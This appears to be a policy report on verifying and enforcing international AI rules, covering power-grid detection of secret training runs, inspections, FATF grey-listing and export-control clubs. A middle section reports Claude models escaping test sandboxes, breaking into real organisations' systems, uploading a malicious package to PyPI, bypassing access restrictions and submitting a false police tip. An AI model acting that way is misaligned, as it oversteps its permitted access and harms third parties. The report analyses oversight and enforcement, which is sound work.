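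Kimpson and colleagues tested the program on simulated five-minute recordings, 200 with a large training run and 200 in which the data centre was serving customers. They set its threshold so that it raised a false alarm in 1% of the recordings without a large run. It detected every training run whose rhythm was fairly steady and 96% of those whose rhythm wandered most. They also simulated operators who were trying to avoid detection. Against the most successful of these, the program still detected 87% of runs within a day, and in a small-scale experiment the evasion almost doubled the computing needed to train an equally good model.

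The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Most commercial smart meters in the United States record only every 15 minutes or every hour, according to Parshall, so inspectors would have to install their own, which requires the owner's consent or legal authority. The method therefore suits a club whose members have agreed to inspections, but it would not help against a site that nobody has found.

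With a 1% false alarm rate for each five-minute period, an honest data centre would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues address this by combining the evidence from many periods. Their combined test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. Even at that rate, a club that started a new test every morning would wrongly flag each honest facility about once every two years.

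Some false alarms would recur rather than happen by chance, because the meter detects regular cycles, not training itself, and some honest work also runs in regular cycles. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of bulk evaluation, in which a developer puts a model through a large batch of tests. A company that tested its models unusually thoroughly could therefore look as if it were secretly training one. For that reason, an alarm would justify sending an inspector but would be weak grounds for exclusion.

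All of these results come from simulations. The training part follows published measurements of real data centres, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the customer-service part themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. Their program also looks for one large, synchronised run. If a facility were allowed to do some training, the meter could not easily show whether a particular rhythm came from the permitted work.

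### Conduct inside a declared facility

Parshall separates two jobs for inspectors. The first is to establish that they know about every chip that could train a powerful model, and the second is to check that owners use the known chips as declared. The power grid study concerns only the first. Many of the AI rules that a club might want to enforce concern how a company trains and tests its models, not how many chips it has or whether those chips are being used for training.

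Power meters, satellite photos and chip sales records would probably not have revealed that a penalty reached the model's written reasoning in Google's accidental training run. Changing what the penalty applied to would have made hardly any difference to the electricity the run used. Power readings would have shown that training was under way, but Google had no reason to deny that. Either way, satellites would have photographed the same building, and sales records would have listed the same chips.

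Skipped tests are even harder to detect, because the chips that would have run them do other work and the data centre stays as busy as before. If a company secretly lets its own staff use a new model for several months, its machines do the same kind of work as when they serve paying customers, so a meter reading cannot show who is using them or which model they are running.

On-site inspectors can do more if they are allowed to examine records as well as machines. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors. Three of the eight would also let inspectors rerun work that a company had declared. The company would hand over the code, data and saved copies of the model from a training run, and the inspectors would repeat part of the run to check whether they got the same result. This could expose a forbidden training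 method if the records included the scoring rules. It would be much more intrusive than counting chips, because the records contain many of a company's most valuable secrets.

An inspector can read the test results in a log but needs some independent reason to believe that the log is complete. A rule that names the required tests in advance helps because it makes a missing result easy to spot. A requirement to publish also helps. For example, an unannounced change to a company's published safety framework is one of the easier breaches to catch because anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new one. Without a list of required tests or a published document to check against, an inspector may have to rely on a witness.

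### Insiders, and the Soviet biological weapons programme

Employees can report things that leave no physical trace, such as a manager's decision to drop a test. But they do not always come forward quickly. The Soviet Union hid a very large breach of an arms treaty for more than 14 years, even though thousands of its citizens took part.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. The convention did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

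By then the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Some of its institutes did make these, but they also worked on weapons that used anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. The weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Western intelligence agencies had satellite pictures of some of the sites, but from above, a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

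In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and when its doctors presented their evidence in the United States in 1988, several American scientists found the explanation plausible. One of them, the biologist Matthew Meselson, later led an investigation in Russia, which showed in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Although the leak killed dozens of people, outsiders had been unable to confirm it for years because they could not get to the site and the government had another explanation for the deaths.

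The breakthrough came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while on a business trip to France. He described a programme much larger than Western governments had believed. Britain and the United States raised it privately with the Soviet leadership, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The experts saw equipment that they thought had no convincing civilian purpose, but their hosts continued to deny having worked on weapons. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. That year Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States and supplied many more details.

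The inspectors knew where to go and what to ask because of Pasechnik's testimony. Without it, they might have accepted the civilian explanations, if the Soviet government had let them in at all. The case also shows that the number of people involved is a poor guide to when a secret will come out. If everyone who knows about a violation has a 1% chance each year of telling an outsider, independently of the others, the chance that at least one talks within a year is about 10% with ten people and 63% with a hundred. With ten thousand, somebody would talk every few days on average, so on those assumptions the Soviet secret should have come out almost at once. But many employees knew only about their own part of the work, and anyone who talked risked a long prison sentence or worse.

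An employee of an AI company can usually resign, join a rival or call a journalist. This freedom should speed up disclosure, and rewards and legal protection could help. A secret training run spread over 131 sites would need technicians to repair the machines, and Parshall points out that electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice the installation. A small breach may involve very few people, and perhaps five would know that a company had skipped a test.

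Insiders can also be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The American government used his story to argue for the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted he had made the story up. A club that excluded companies on the word of one former employee would sooner or later punish an innocent company. Testimony is most useful when it points to something inspectors can check, such as a particular log file or building.

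### When the developer does not know

A developer can also be unaware of its own breach, as Anthropic was of its training errors. In several more cases in 2026, Anthropic found out what its models had done only months later.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the computers of real organisations on three occasions. The models were taking part in hacking exercises against fictional targets, and their instructions said that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic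 and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, about three months before Anthropic learned of it. Irregular had not noticed the incidents either. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the break-in. In the most serious case, a model had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Unlike a skipped test, an intrusion has an identifiable victim, but the victim can report it only after noticing it.

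An outsider did notice another of the incidents, in which a model uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 computers downloaded and ran it. PyPI's security system removed the program after about an hour, but the removal does not seem to have led anybody to Anthropic as the source. Anthropic informed PyPI after its own search.

Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth intrusion, which happened in January and came to light only in August. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts, the written records of what a model does during a test. Anthropic noticed them while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million that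 showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

If a company with complete access to its own records can miss an incident for seven months, an outside inspector with a few weeks and a sample of the files could easily miss one too. But preparing for an outside review led Anthropic to look at its records again, and it found the fourth incident before METR did.

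A third report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), followed on 9 October. It lists further actions Claude took on real websites and servers, including exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and working around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the effects as minimal.

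In one case, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, writing that it might have seen somebody who matched the description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the site contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

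The site logged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks later. They already had the evidence, but nothing about the message showed that an AI model had written it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

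That complaint combines the time before a company discovers an event with any time it then spends concealing it, and a club should treat the two differently. Anthropic was unaware of the three intrusions in the July report for up to three months. It identified them on 24 July, began notifying the victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July, so very little of the delay could have been concealment. For the police tip, Fortune gives the dates of the event and the notification but not the date of discovery, so nobody can tell how much of the twelve weeks was ignorance and how much was concealment.

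The difference matters for deterrence because a threat can influence only the decisions people make. A penalty could not have persuaded Anthropic to report the April intrusion in May, when it did not know about it, but it could have persuaded the company to monitor its tests more closely. Anthropic says that watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Punishing companies only for events they knew about would give them a reason not to look, so a club could require its members to search their records at fixed intervals and report what they find within, say, a week of finding it.

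To enforce the reporting deadline, the club would need to establish when the company first knew of the violation. To gain time, a company could claim that it discovered the violation later than it did. Inspectors could compare the claim with the dates of internal alerts and messages, or question the staff who reviewed them. This is a narrower task than reading hundreds of millions of transcripts, but it also depends on access to the company's records and on employees willing to answer truthfully.

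## Closing markets to uncertified countries, and the record of financial grey-listing

Inspectors need legal authority or the company's consent to examine a company's records, and a national government can usually grant that authority. One proposal for AI would therefore pressure governments to supervise their AI developers. Countries that failed to do so would lose access to other countries' markets and chips. Governments already use a milder version of this threat to combat money laundering, and economists have measured what it costs the targeted countries.

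### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify the countries that enforce them. The plan would not cover systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

A country that wanted a certificate would first need suitable laws. Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which a developer would need a licence to train or release any model whose training took more than about 10²⁴ operations. The developer would have to tell its national regulator in advance about the data, training method and hardware. The company itself would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence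 too. They could not provide computing power to unlicensed developers, and they would have to report customers who were training the most capable models.

Next, the international body would examine the country's laws and its regulator's ability to enforce them. Members would block imports of AI products from any country that did not get a certificate. The ban would extend to ordinary goods made using AI from an uncertified country, so a carmaker could lose a foreign market because its engineers had used one of that country's models. Members could also refuse to sell chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

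One option is to require countries to write these trade bans into their own law before they can get a certificate. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk its own certificate, and enforcement would continue unless somebody acted to stop it. Antigua's case shows why this might help, since it won its gambling dispute but never used the penalty. The weak point, as Trager and colleagues admit, is that if a few key markets left, others could follow one after another.

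The proposal would certify countries rather than companies mainly to protect secrets. International inspectors who examined the leading laboratories would learn methods that rival governments want. National regulators would therefore inspect the companies, and the international body would check the regulators. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the body to inspect its companies directly. Relying on national regulators leaves the certifier dependent on governments that may want their own companies to win.

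The licensing thresholds also leave a gap. By Parshall's figures, a site with just under 1,000 H100 chips could complete 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks. The developer would need a licence for that run but the data centre would not, so only the developer would have to report it. The thresholds are examples, and Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust the training-run threshold.

Customs officers would have trouble enforcing the import ban, because a car looks the same whichever AI model its designers used. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests, handles a similar problem by tracing wood through a chain of certified traders. But an engineer can use a foreign model over the internet in a few minutes, which is much harder to trace than a shipment of logs. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.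 The import ban would thus create a new kind of hidden violation, by companies in certified countries. A ban on exporting chips would be easier to police, because chips are physical goods.

Trager and colleagues think international trade law would probably allow such bans, because it makes exceptions for safety and national security. A country that relied on the safety exception might have to show that its ban contributed to safety and that no milder measure was reasonably available. An uncertified country could then object that certificates reveal very little about the conduct of laboratories, and the defence would be weak if that were true.

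Trager and colleagues wanted governments to use a global summit to set milestones for the new system and agree on its structure within the following six months. The first such summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, produced a joint declaration on AI risks but no timetable for a certifying body.

### Why aviation and shipping are easier cases

The proposal borrows from three existing systems. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground airlines, but the American aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls below the international standard, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet that standard. In shipping, the International Maritime Organization audits governments,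 and other countries can detain ships from a country that falls short or refuse them entry to port. The third system deals with money laundering and relies on banks.

Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the aviation agency, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts must explain much of this improvement. Crashes are also public, and investigators can examine the wreckage, so a country with careless oversight is likely to attract attention eventually. AI rules would often lack this advantage. Money laundering is a closer match for secret training or skipped tests because it works only if nobody notices it.

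### How a country gets on and off the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, and it has a staff of about 65 in Paris, according to Lawfare. Under its 40 recommendations, which are not legally binding, governments should, among other things, make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

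*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how a FATF evaluation works. FATF agrees a timetable with the country at least six months before the evaluators visit, and the country then has to supply its laws, data and other evidence. A team of about five experts, with at least one specialist each in law, finance and policing, spends around ten working days in the country. The team and the government then exchange comments on a draft report for at least 27 weeks. FATF's members settle the final wording at a plenary meeting, where they can overrule both the team and the country.

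A country that does badly usually gets about a year to improve. If serious weaknesses remain, the members can put it on the grey list, officially the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". The government commits to an action plan with deadlines, and FATF reviews its progress and updates the list every February, June and October. After the country completes the plan, inspectors visit to confirm that the reforms are in place, and the members decide whether to take the country off the list. Political interests can influence these decisions.

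Countries that do not cooperate go on a separate blacklist. FATF asks other governments to make their banks check dealings with these countries more closely and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. In February 2021, the grey list had 19 countries and the blacklist had only two, Iran and North Korea (Kida and Paetzold 2021, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*).

Many countries return to the grey list after leaving it. Lagarda and Verastegui date the listings of 86 countries since 2000, and about a third of those countries were listed at least twice. Panama was listed three times, from 2000 to 2001, from 2014 to 2016 and from 2019 to 2023. Some countries may have returned because they let their reforms lapse, and others because the test had become harder.

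### How banks turn a list into a cost

FATF's grey list gives banks and investors a simple signal of risk, and some respond by moving money elsewhere. FATF does not tell banks to stop doing business with listed countries, so the cost to those countries comes from the banks' own decisions. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls this market enforcement.

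Small countries are vulnerable to grey-listing because their banks rely on larger foreign ones. A bank in Jamaica, for instance, needs an account with a bank abroad, called a correspondent, to handle dollar payments for its customers. The correspondent must check those payments and risks a large fine if it handles dirty money. After a grey-listing, it may find that the extra checks cost more than it earns from the Jamaican bank and close the account.

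Much of this can happen automatically. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that many banks use software to sort countries by risk and typically update these ratings when FATF publishes its list. A payment that once went through without human review may then wait for an employee to check it. According to UCLA's summary of Morse's later book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the listed country's own banks then suffer from the loss of foreign lending and press their government for new laws.

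Market enforcement has a big advantage over trade penalties because the companies that carry it out can benefit, while trade penalties also hurt whoever imposes them. A bank that leaves a risky country avoids the risk of fines and the cost of extra checks. A certificate for AI oversight could work the same way if insurers, cloud providers and large customers used it to judge risk. But banks respond to the grey list because regulators fine them for handling criminal money, so a business that buys an AI service from a badly supervised country would need to face comparable liability. The import bans in the proposal are one way to create it.

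### How much grey-listing costs

The cost of grey-listing is hard to estimate because listed countries tend to have weak institutions, which might have put off investors anyway. Researchers have tried several ways to separate the two effects.

Kida and Paetzold used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies. Of these, 28 had spent time on the grey list. They compared foreign money flowing into a country during the seven quarters around its listing with inflows at other times. They used lasso, a machine-learning method, to choose control variables from 2,842 candidates, including versions of exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates. They estimated that grey-listing reduced inflows by 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 10.5%. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, that is $760 million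 less foreign investment and lending each quarter. Only one in four emerging and developing countries had a bigger quarterly drop in inflows during the global financial crisis.

The estimate depends on the period chosen, and fell to 4.8% when Kida and Paetzold looked only one quarter either side of the listing. The quarters around a listing made up only 0.7% of their data, so a few unusual cases could have strongly affected the estimate.

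Lagarda and Verastegui used more recent data, running to 2024 for some measures, and included more listed countries, 45 out of 86. The first of their two methods resembles Kida and Paetzold's but allows more flexibly for other influences on the flow of money. With it, they estimated that capital inflows fell by 2.3% of quarterly GDP, less than a third of the earlier figure.

The second method tests for a sudden change in the quarter when FATF publishes its decision. A country's institutions do not suddenly get worse in that quarter, so a sharp drop suggests that the listing itself had an effect. The method can also measure how much money returns when a country leaves the list. The table gives the results as a percentage of one quarter's GDP.

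| Money entering the country | Average change around listing | Sudden change at listing | Sudden change at delisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank payments | −1.8 | −1.25 | +0.76 |
| Capital inflows | −2.3 | −1.43 | +0.86 |
| Foreign-exchange inflows | −0.9 | −1.17 | about +0.8 |

The average change in foreign-exchange inflows is not statistically significant, and all the results in that row are weaker. In the other two rows, the sudden drop is smaller than the average change, which makes sense if some banks and investors act before the official announcement. A 1.43% drop lasting one quarter would equal about 0.36% of a year's GDP.

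As a check, Lagarda and Verastegui randomly moved each country's listing to other FATF announcement dates and repeated the calculation 500 times. The false dates produced effects close to zero, so it is unlikely that something else about FATF's calendar caused the drops. The results for money leaving the country are much less reliable. For bank payments, the paper's tables are inconsistent on whether the outflow rose or fell at listing.

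After delisting, countries recovered roughly 40% to 70% of what they had lost. Lagarda and Verastegui suggest that banks take longer to rebuild a relationship than to end one. This method covers only about a year after delisting, so more of the money may return later. But if part of the loss is lasting, a government has more reason to avoid being listed than to hurry off the list afterwards.

Payment records provide similar evidence. Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016), as reported by Kida and Paetzold, found that a country received 7% to 10% fewer payments from the rest of the world after FATF put it on the list, but found no consistent change in the number it sent. They used monthly counts of payments from 2004 to 2014 over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers.

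Other studies found little or no effect. Kudrle (2009) examined 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 and found no systematic effect on their share of offshore banking. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro used annual data for 126 countries and found no significant fall in bank inflows. Lagarda and Verastegui argue that annual figures can hide a short, sharp drop, which is a reasonable explanation for some of the difference.

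Morse found that grey-listing reduced cross-border bank lending by around 15%, but the data included only ten grey-listed countries. In a larger sample, with all 47 countries listed in the period studied and 88 never listed, the estimated fall is under 3% and could easily be due to chance. Banks also have other information, such as competing official lists and detailed reports on individual customers, so a weak response to FATF's list would not be surprising.

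The evidence suggests that grey-listing does reduce incoming money, but only modestly, probably by an amount nearer to the 2026 estimates than to 7.6% of GDP. Blacklisting may be more serious. In *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, Nershi (2024) compared blacklisted economies with composites of similar countries that FATF had not listed, and found a significant fall in GDP per head in some cases.

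For AI, the differences in how grey-listing affects countries matter more than the average effect. Lagarda and Verastegui found that capital inflows fell at the time of listing by 1.6% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 0.85% in advanced ones. The countries with the leading AI companies are mostly rich or very large, so a penalty that deters Jamaica might not deter them. A trade ban by most major markets would be much harsher than a grey-listing, but it would also cost those markets more to impose.

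Deterrence depends on the loss a government expects, so the list may prompt reforms even if the true loss is small. But such a threat is fragile, because if a few governments ignored the list and came to no harm, others might follow their example.

### Whether listing reduces money laundering

None of these estimates shows whether money laundering falls after a listing. Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge this. Their data combine legal and illegal money, and they conclude that some of the lost inflow must have been lawful business. Criminals could also respond by moving their money through informal transfer services or cryptocurrency, which the data do not cover.

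Kida and Paetzold looked for signs of such a shift in "net errors and omissions", the part of a country's international accounts that statisticians cannot explain. It rose slightly when a country was listed, but by much less than recorded inflows fell. Most of the lost inflows therefore seem to have stopped rather than continued unrecorded. This is only weak evidence about criminals' money, which may be a small part of the total.

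Nobody has a good measure of how much money is laundered. GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* puts the amount at between $1.6 trillion and $4 trillion a year, a range so wide that nobody would notice if grey-listing had reduced laundering by a fifth.

The record is better for legislation, which researchers can observe. Morse found that FATF's listings significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism. Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They add that it is hard to tell whether FATF has reduced money laundering.

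A government can pass the required laws, set up an agency and leave the grey list without doing much to stop money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui cite work by Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2025), who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, with real economic costs. The number of countries that return to the list fits this argument, although stricter standards could also explain the returns.

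Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested firms' conduct directly in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,000 emails to firms around the world that set up companies for clients, and asked for help forming a company whose owner would be hard to trace. International standards require such firms to identify their clients, but nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification. Firms in well-known tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure from FATF and others, followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. This may be a sign that pressure works, but it also means that a country's standing in international finance was a poor guide to what its firms would do when they thought nobody was checking.

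FATF took Panama off the grey list in February 2016. Less than two months later, newspapers began publishing the Panama Papers, a huge leak of documents from a Panamanian law firm that had helped clients around the world hide their wealth. Most of the documents were older than Panama's reforms, so they don't prove that the reforms had failed. But the public learned what the firm had been doing from a leak rather than from an evaluation.

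The other case involves Danske Bank, Denmark's largest. Between 2007 and 2015, its small branch in Estonia handled about €200 billion for foreign customers, much of it suspicious. An employee warned the bank's management in 2013, but the full scale became public only in 2018. Neither Denmark nor Estonia has been on the grey list. Danske later paid about $2 billion to settle criminal and civil cases, but Nershi found that financial institutions generally did not suffer financial losses after news that they were involved in a laundering investigation.

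Besides reviewing a country's legislation, FATF's evaluators judge whether it achieves 11 practical results, such as investigating launderers and confiscating their money. A new round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years. Lagarda and Verastegui expect its greater emphasis on effectiveness to make good ratings harder to get. It is too early to know whether this will change how banks behave. Evaluators will still depend largely on official records and a short visit. A low number of prosecutions, like a low number of failed doping tests, could mean either that violations are rare or that they go undetected.

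### Tax havens and the deposits that moved

A campaign against tax evasion shows more clearly how people respond when countries comply on paper, because researchers could track some of the money. In April 2009 the G20 governments threatened tax havens with economic sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information with other countries. By the end of the year the havens had signed more than 300.

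Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, used confidential banking statistics on how much money each country's residents keep in each haven, so they could check how, say, French deposits in Switzerland changed after the two countries signed a treaty. On average, a treaty reduced such deposits by about 11%. There was little sign that the owners had brought their money home. Deposits tended to move to havens that had no treaty with the owner's country, so the least cooperative havens gained business.

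The G20 had measured compliance by counting treaties, and a haven could sign the required 12 while leaving many countries without one. The treaties were also weak. A haven generally had to hand over information only when a foreign tax office asked about a particular person, and the tax office needed grounds for suspicion before it could ask. Governments later introduced automatic exchange, in which banks report foreign customers' accounts every year without waiting for a request.

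AI developers could respond in a similar way. A company that wanted to avoid a strict regulator could rent computing power in a country with a more lenient one, possibly without leaving the group of certified countries. The certified country with the loosest oversight would attract the most business. To prevent this, members would have to apply the rule to the company as well as the place, so that a developer training its models abroad would still answer to its home regulator.

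### What a certifier of AI oversight could see

A certifier could easily check whether a country has a licensing law, a regulator with a budget and a list of required tests. It would be harder to find out whether a laboratory ran the tests honestly or whether it avoided penalizing its model's written reasoning. Denmark's bank supervisors and anti-money-laundering laws did not prevent money laundering through Danske Bank's Estonian branch.

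Excluding whole countries also weakens each laboratory's incentive to comply. In the deterrence formula, (p − q)L ≥ G, the term p − q is how much a violation raises a laboratory's own risk of exclusion. But all the laboratories in a country keep or lose access to foreign markets together, depending on whether the country keeps its certificate, even if only some of them followed the rules. In a country with many developers, one laboratory's secret violation hardly changes that outcome, so p and q are almost equal. The threat then gives the laboratory very little reason to comply, even if the loss would be large.

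The threat does give the government a reason to supervise its laboratories, and the government can punish a violator individually with fines or by withdrawing its licence. Deterrence then depends on whether the national regulator can detect hidden violations, the same problem an international inspector would face. The regulator has more legal power than an inspector and can visit more often, but it may hesitate to report what it finds if the report could lead to the country losing its certificate, especially in a country with only one or two leading developers. A certifier would therefore have to avoid marking countries down for every violation their regulators uncovered.

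Slow evaluations would also be a problem. If they came once every six years, as in FATF's current round, a government that relaxed its supervision at a random moment would wait three years on average for the next one. FATF's procedure then takes at least six more months before the plenary discusses the report. A developer could complete several generations of models in that time and would keep any advantage it gained. Shorter, unannounced checks would suit AI better, and each could be limited to a few training runs.

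A certifier could usefully pick a past training run at random and compare the regulator's file with the laboratory's own logs. The two might not match if the laboratory had repeated a test until it passed, or changed its training method without telling anyone. The certifier would learn something about both the laboratory's conduct and the regulator's ability to detect problems. Findley and colleagues similarly studied company-formation firms by testing what they did rather than reading the laws that applied to them.

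Such a check would require access to the records that the proposal is meant to keep from foreigners. Trager and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with a similar conflict. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to consider intelligence from member states. To protect their sources, it limited access to a few employees, who signed confidentiality agreements, and punished leaks. An AI certifier could adopt similar rules. Trager and colleagues still expect governments at the technological frontier to withhold some information that would be useful for safety, and a certifier would most need to understand those governments' laboratories.

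## Export-control clubs and access to chips

Under Trager and colleagues' plan, members could refuse to sell chips to a country without a certificate. Governments have long used similar restrictions to keep weapons technology from rivals. They coordinate through supplier clubs, in which governments whose companies make something dangerous or strategically valuable agree on rules for exporting it. Secrecy is a constant problem for these clubs, because exporters can lie about what they are shipping and buyers about what the goods are for.

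### How a supplier club works

The largest club today is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 48 governments. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, traces it to India's first nuclear test in 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven supplier countries began meeting in London the next year, and by 1978 they had agreed on a list of nuclear goods and the conditions for selling them.

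Each member writes the list into its own law. A company that wants to export a listed item, such as a gas centrifuge for enriching uranium, applies to its own government for a licence. The buyer's government has to promise that the item will not help to make a nuclear explosive. Unless the buyer's country is one of the five recognised nuclear powers, it must also accept international inspection of all its nuclear material. A second list covers valves, pumps, lasers and other industrial goods that could help a weapons programme. The members added it in 1992, after discovering that Iraq had diverted such imports to a secret weapons programme.

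A buyer who fails to get a licence in one country might try another, so members tell each other when they refuse a sale. A government that receives a similar application then consults the one that refused. Reitmann reports that members now share less of this information because relations between some of them have worsened. That gives a dishonest buyer a better chance of finding a government that doesn't know about the earlier refusal.

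Nobody checks whether members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group apply its rules correctly. The group describes itself as a voluntary association without legal force. It decides by consensus and leaves every licensing decision to national officials.

From 1950 the United States and its allies ran their embargo on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement" among 15 countries, with about a dozen staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. CoCom kept its lists of controlled goods secret, and a member needed the consent of all the others to sell one of the more sensitive items to a communist country.

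Keeping goods from outsiders is a different task from punishing a member that cheats. CoCom denied technology to the Soviet Union as a military rival, and the Soviets could not earn access by following a safety rule. The Nuclear Suppliers Group offers outsiders trade in return for inspections, so its threat to withhold goods can influence their behavior. But CoCom had no agreed penalty for a member government that ignored the embargo, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group relies on its members' political commitment to follow its guidelines.

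A case from 1976 shows how this could work against an honest member. The Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, wanted to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The American government first refused, but later asked CoCom for an exception because the Soviet Union could buy similar presses from France. CoCom refused because France had never admitted to such sales, which French exporters had made without asking CoCom. Wrubel adds that the United States generally overlooked its allies' evasions until the late 1980s because it feared that pressure would break up the committee.

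### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the Soviet submarines

The affair that ended this tolerance began when an American spy ring told the Soviet Union that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. To make quieter propellers, the Soviet Union needed milling machines that could cut metal very precisely by moving in several directions, or axes, at once. CoCom banned the sale to the Soviet bloc of such machines with more than two axes.

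In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary 50.8% owned by Toshiba Corporation. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, agreed to supply the computers and software to control Toshiba Machine's equipment. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine sold four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million and later four five-axis machines for $10.7 million. The larger machines were two storeys high and weighed 220 tonnes each.

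Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model to a civilian electricity company in Leningrad, and Kongsberg gave Norwegian officials a matching story, but the machines went to a shipyard. Wrubel writes that no Japanese inspector questioned the application or noticed that the company had shipped a different machine from the one on the permit. Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check the machines, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union to install them. Even so, Western intelligence agencies apparently did not find out until 1985.

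It is not certain how they did. According to Japanese officials, the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office threatened in December 1985 to reveal the sales unless somebody paid him, and wrote to CoCom when nobody did. Pentagon officials said they had instead pieced the story together from a series of clues. King's College London treats the accounts as conflicting but says there may have been more than one cause. If the letter was decisive, the companies could have kept the sales secret for longer by paying the manager.

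The Japanese government then denied the violation for about a year. According to *The Toshiba Case (1990)*, an article in a CIA journal by an officer who worked on the affair, the United States presented its first evidence to Japan by the middle of 1986, and Japan denied the allegations. In December a senior American official returned with better evidence, which Japan rejected using information from Toshiba. Norway began a serious investigation early in 1987, while Japan issued another denial. Japan investigated only after reports appeared in the American press, and by July it had admitted the violation. A certifier of AI oversight could face the same difficulty if a national regulator answered its questions by asking the suspected laboratory.

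Individual governments and a Japanese court imposed the penalties, not CoCom. *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* (Los Angeles Times) covers the trial, and *Executive Order 12661* (National Archives, 1988) contains the American sanctions.

| Date | Who acted | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| May 1987 | Japanese government | Banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and its export broker from selling them machine tools for three months |
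| 1987 | Norwegian government | Closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager |
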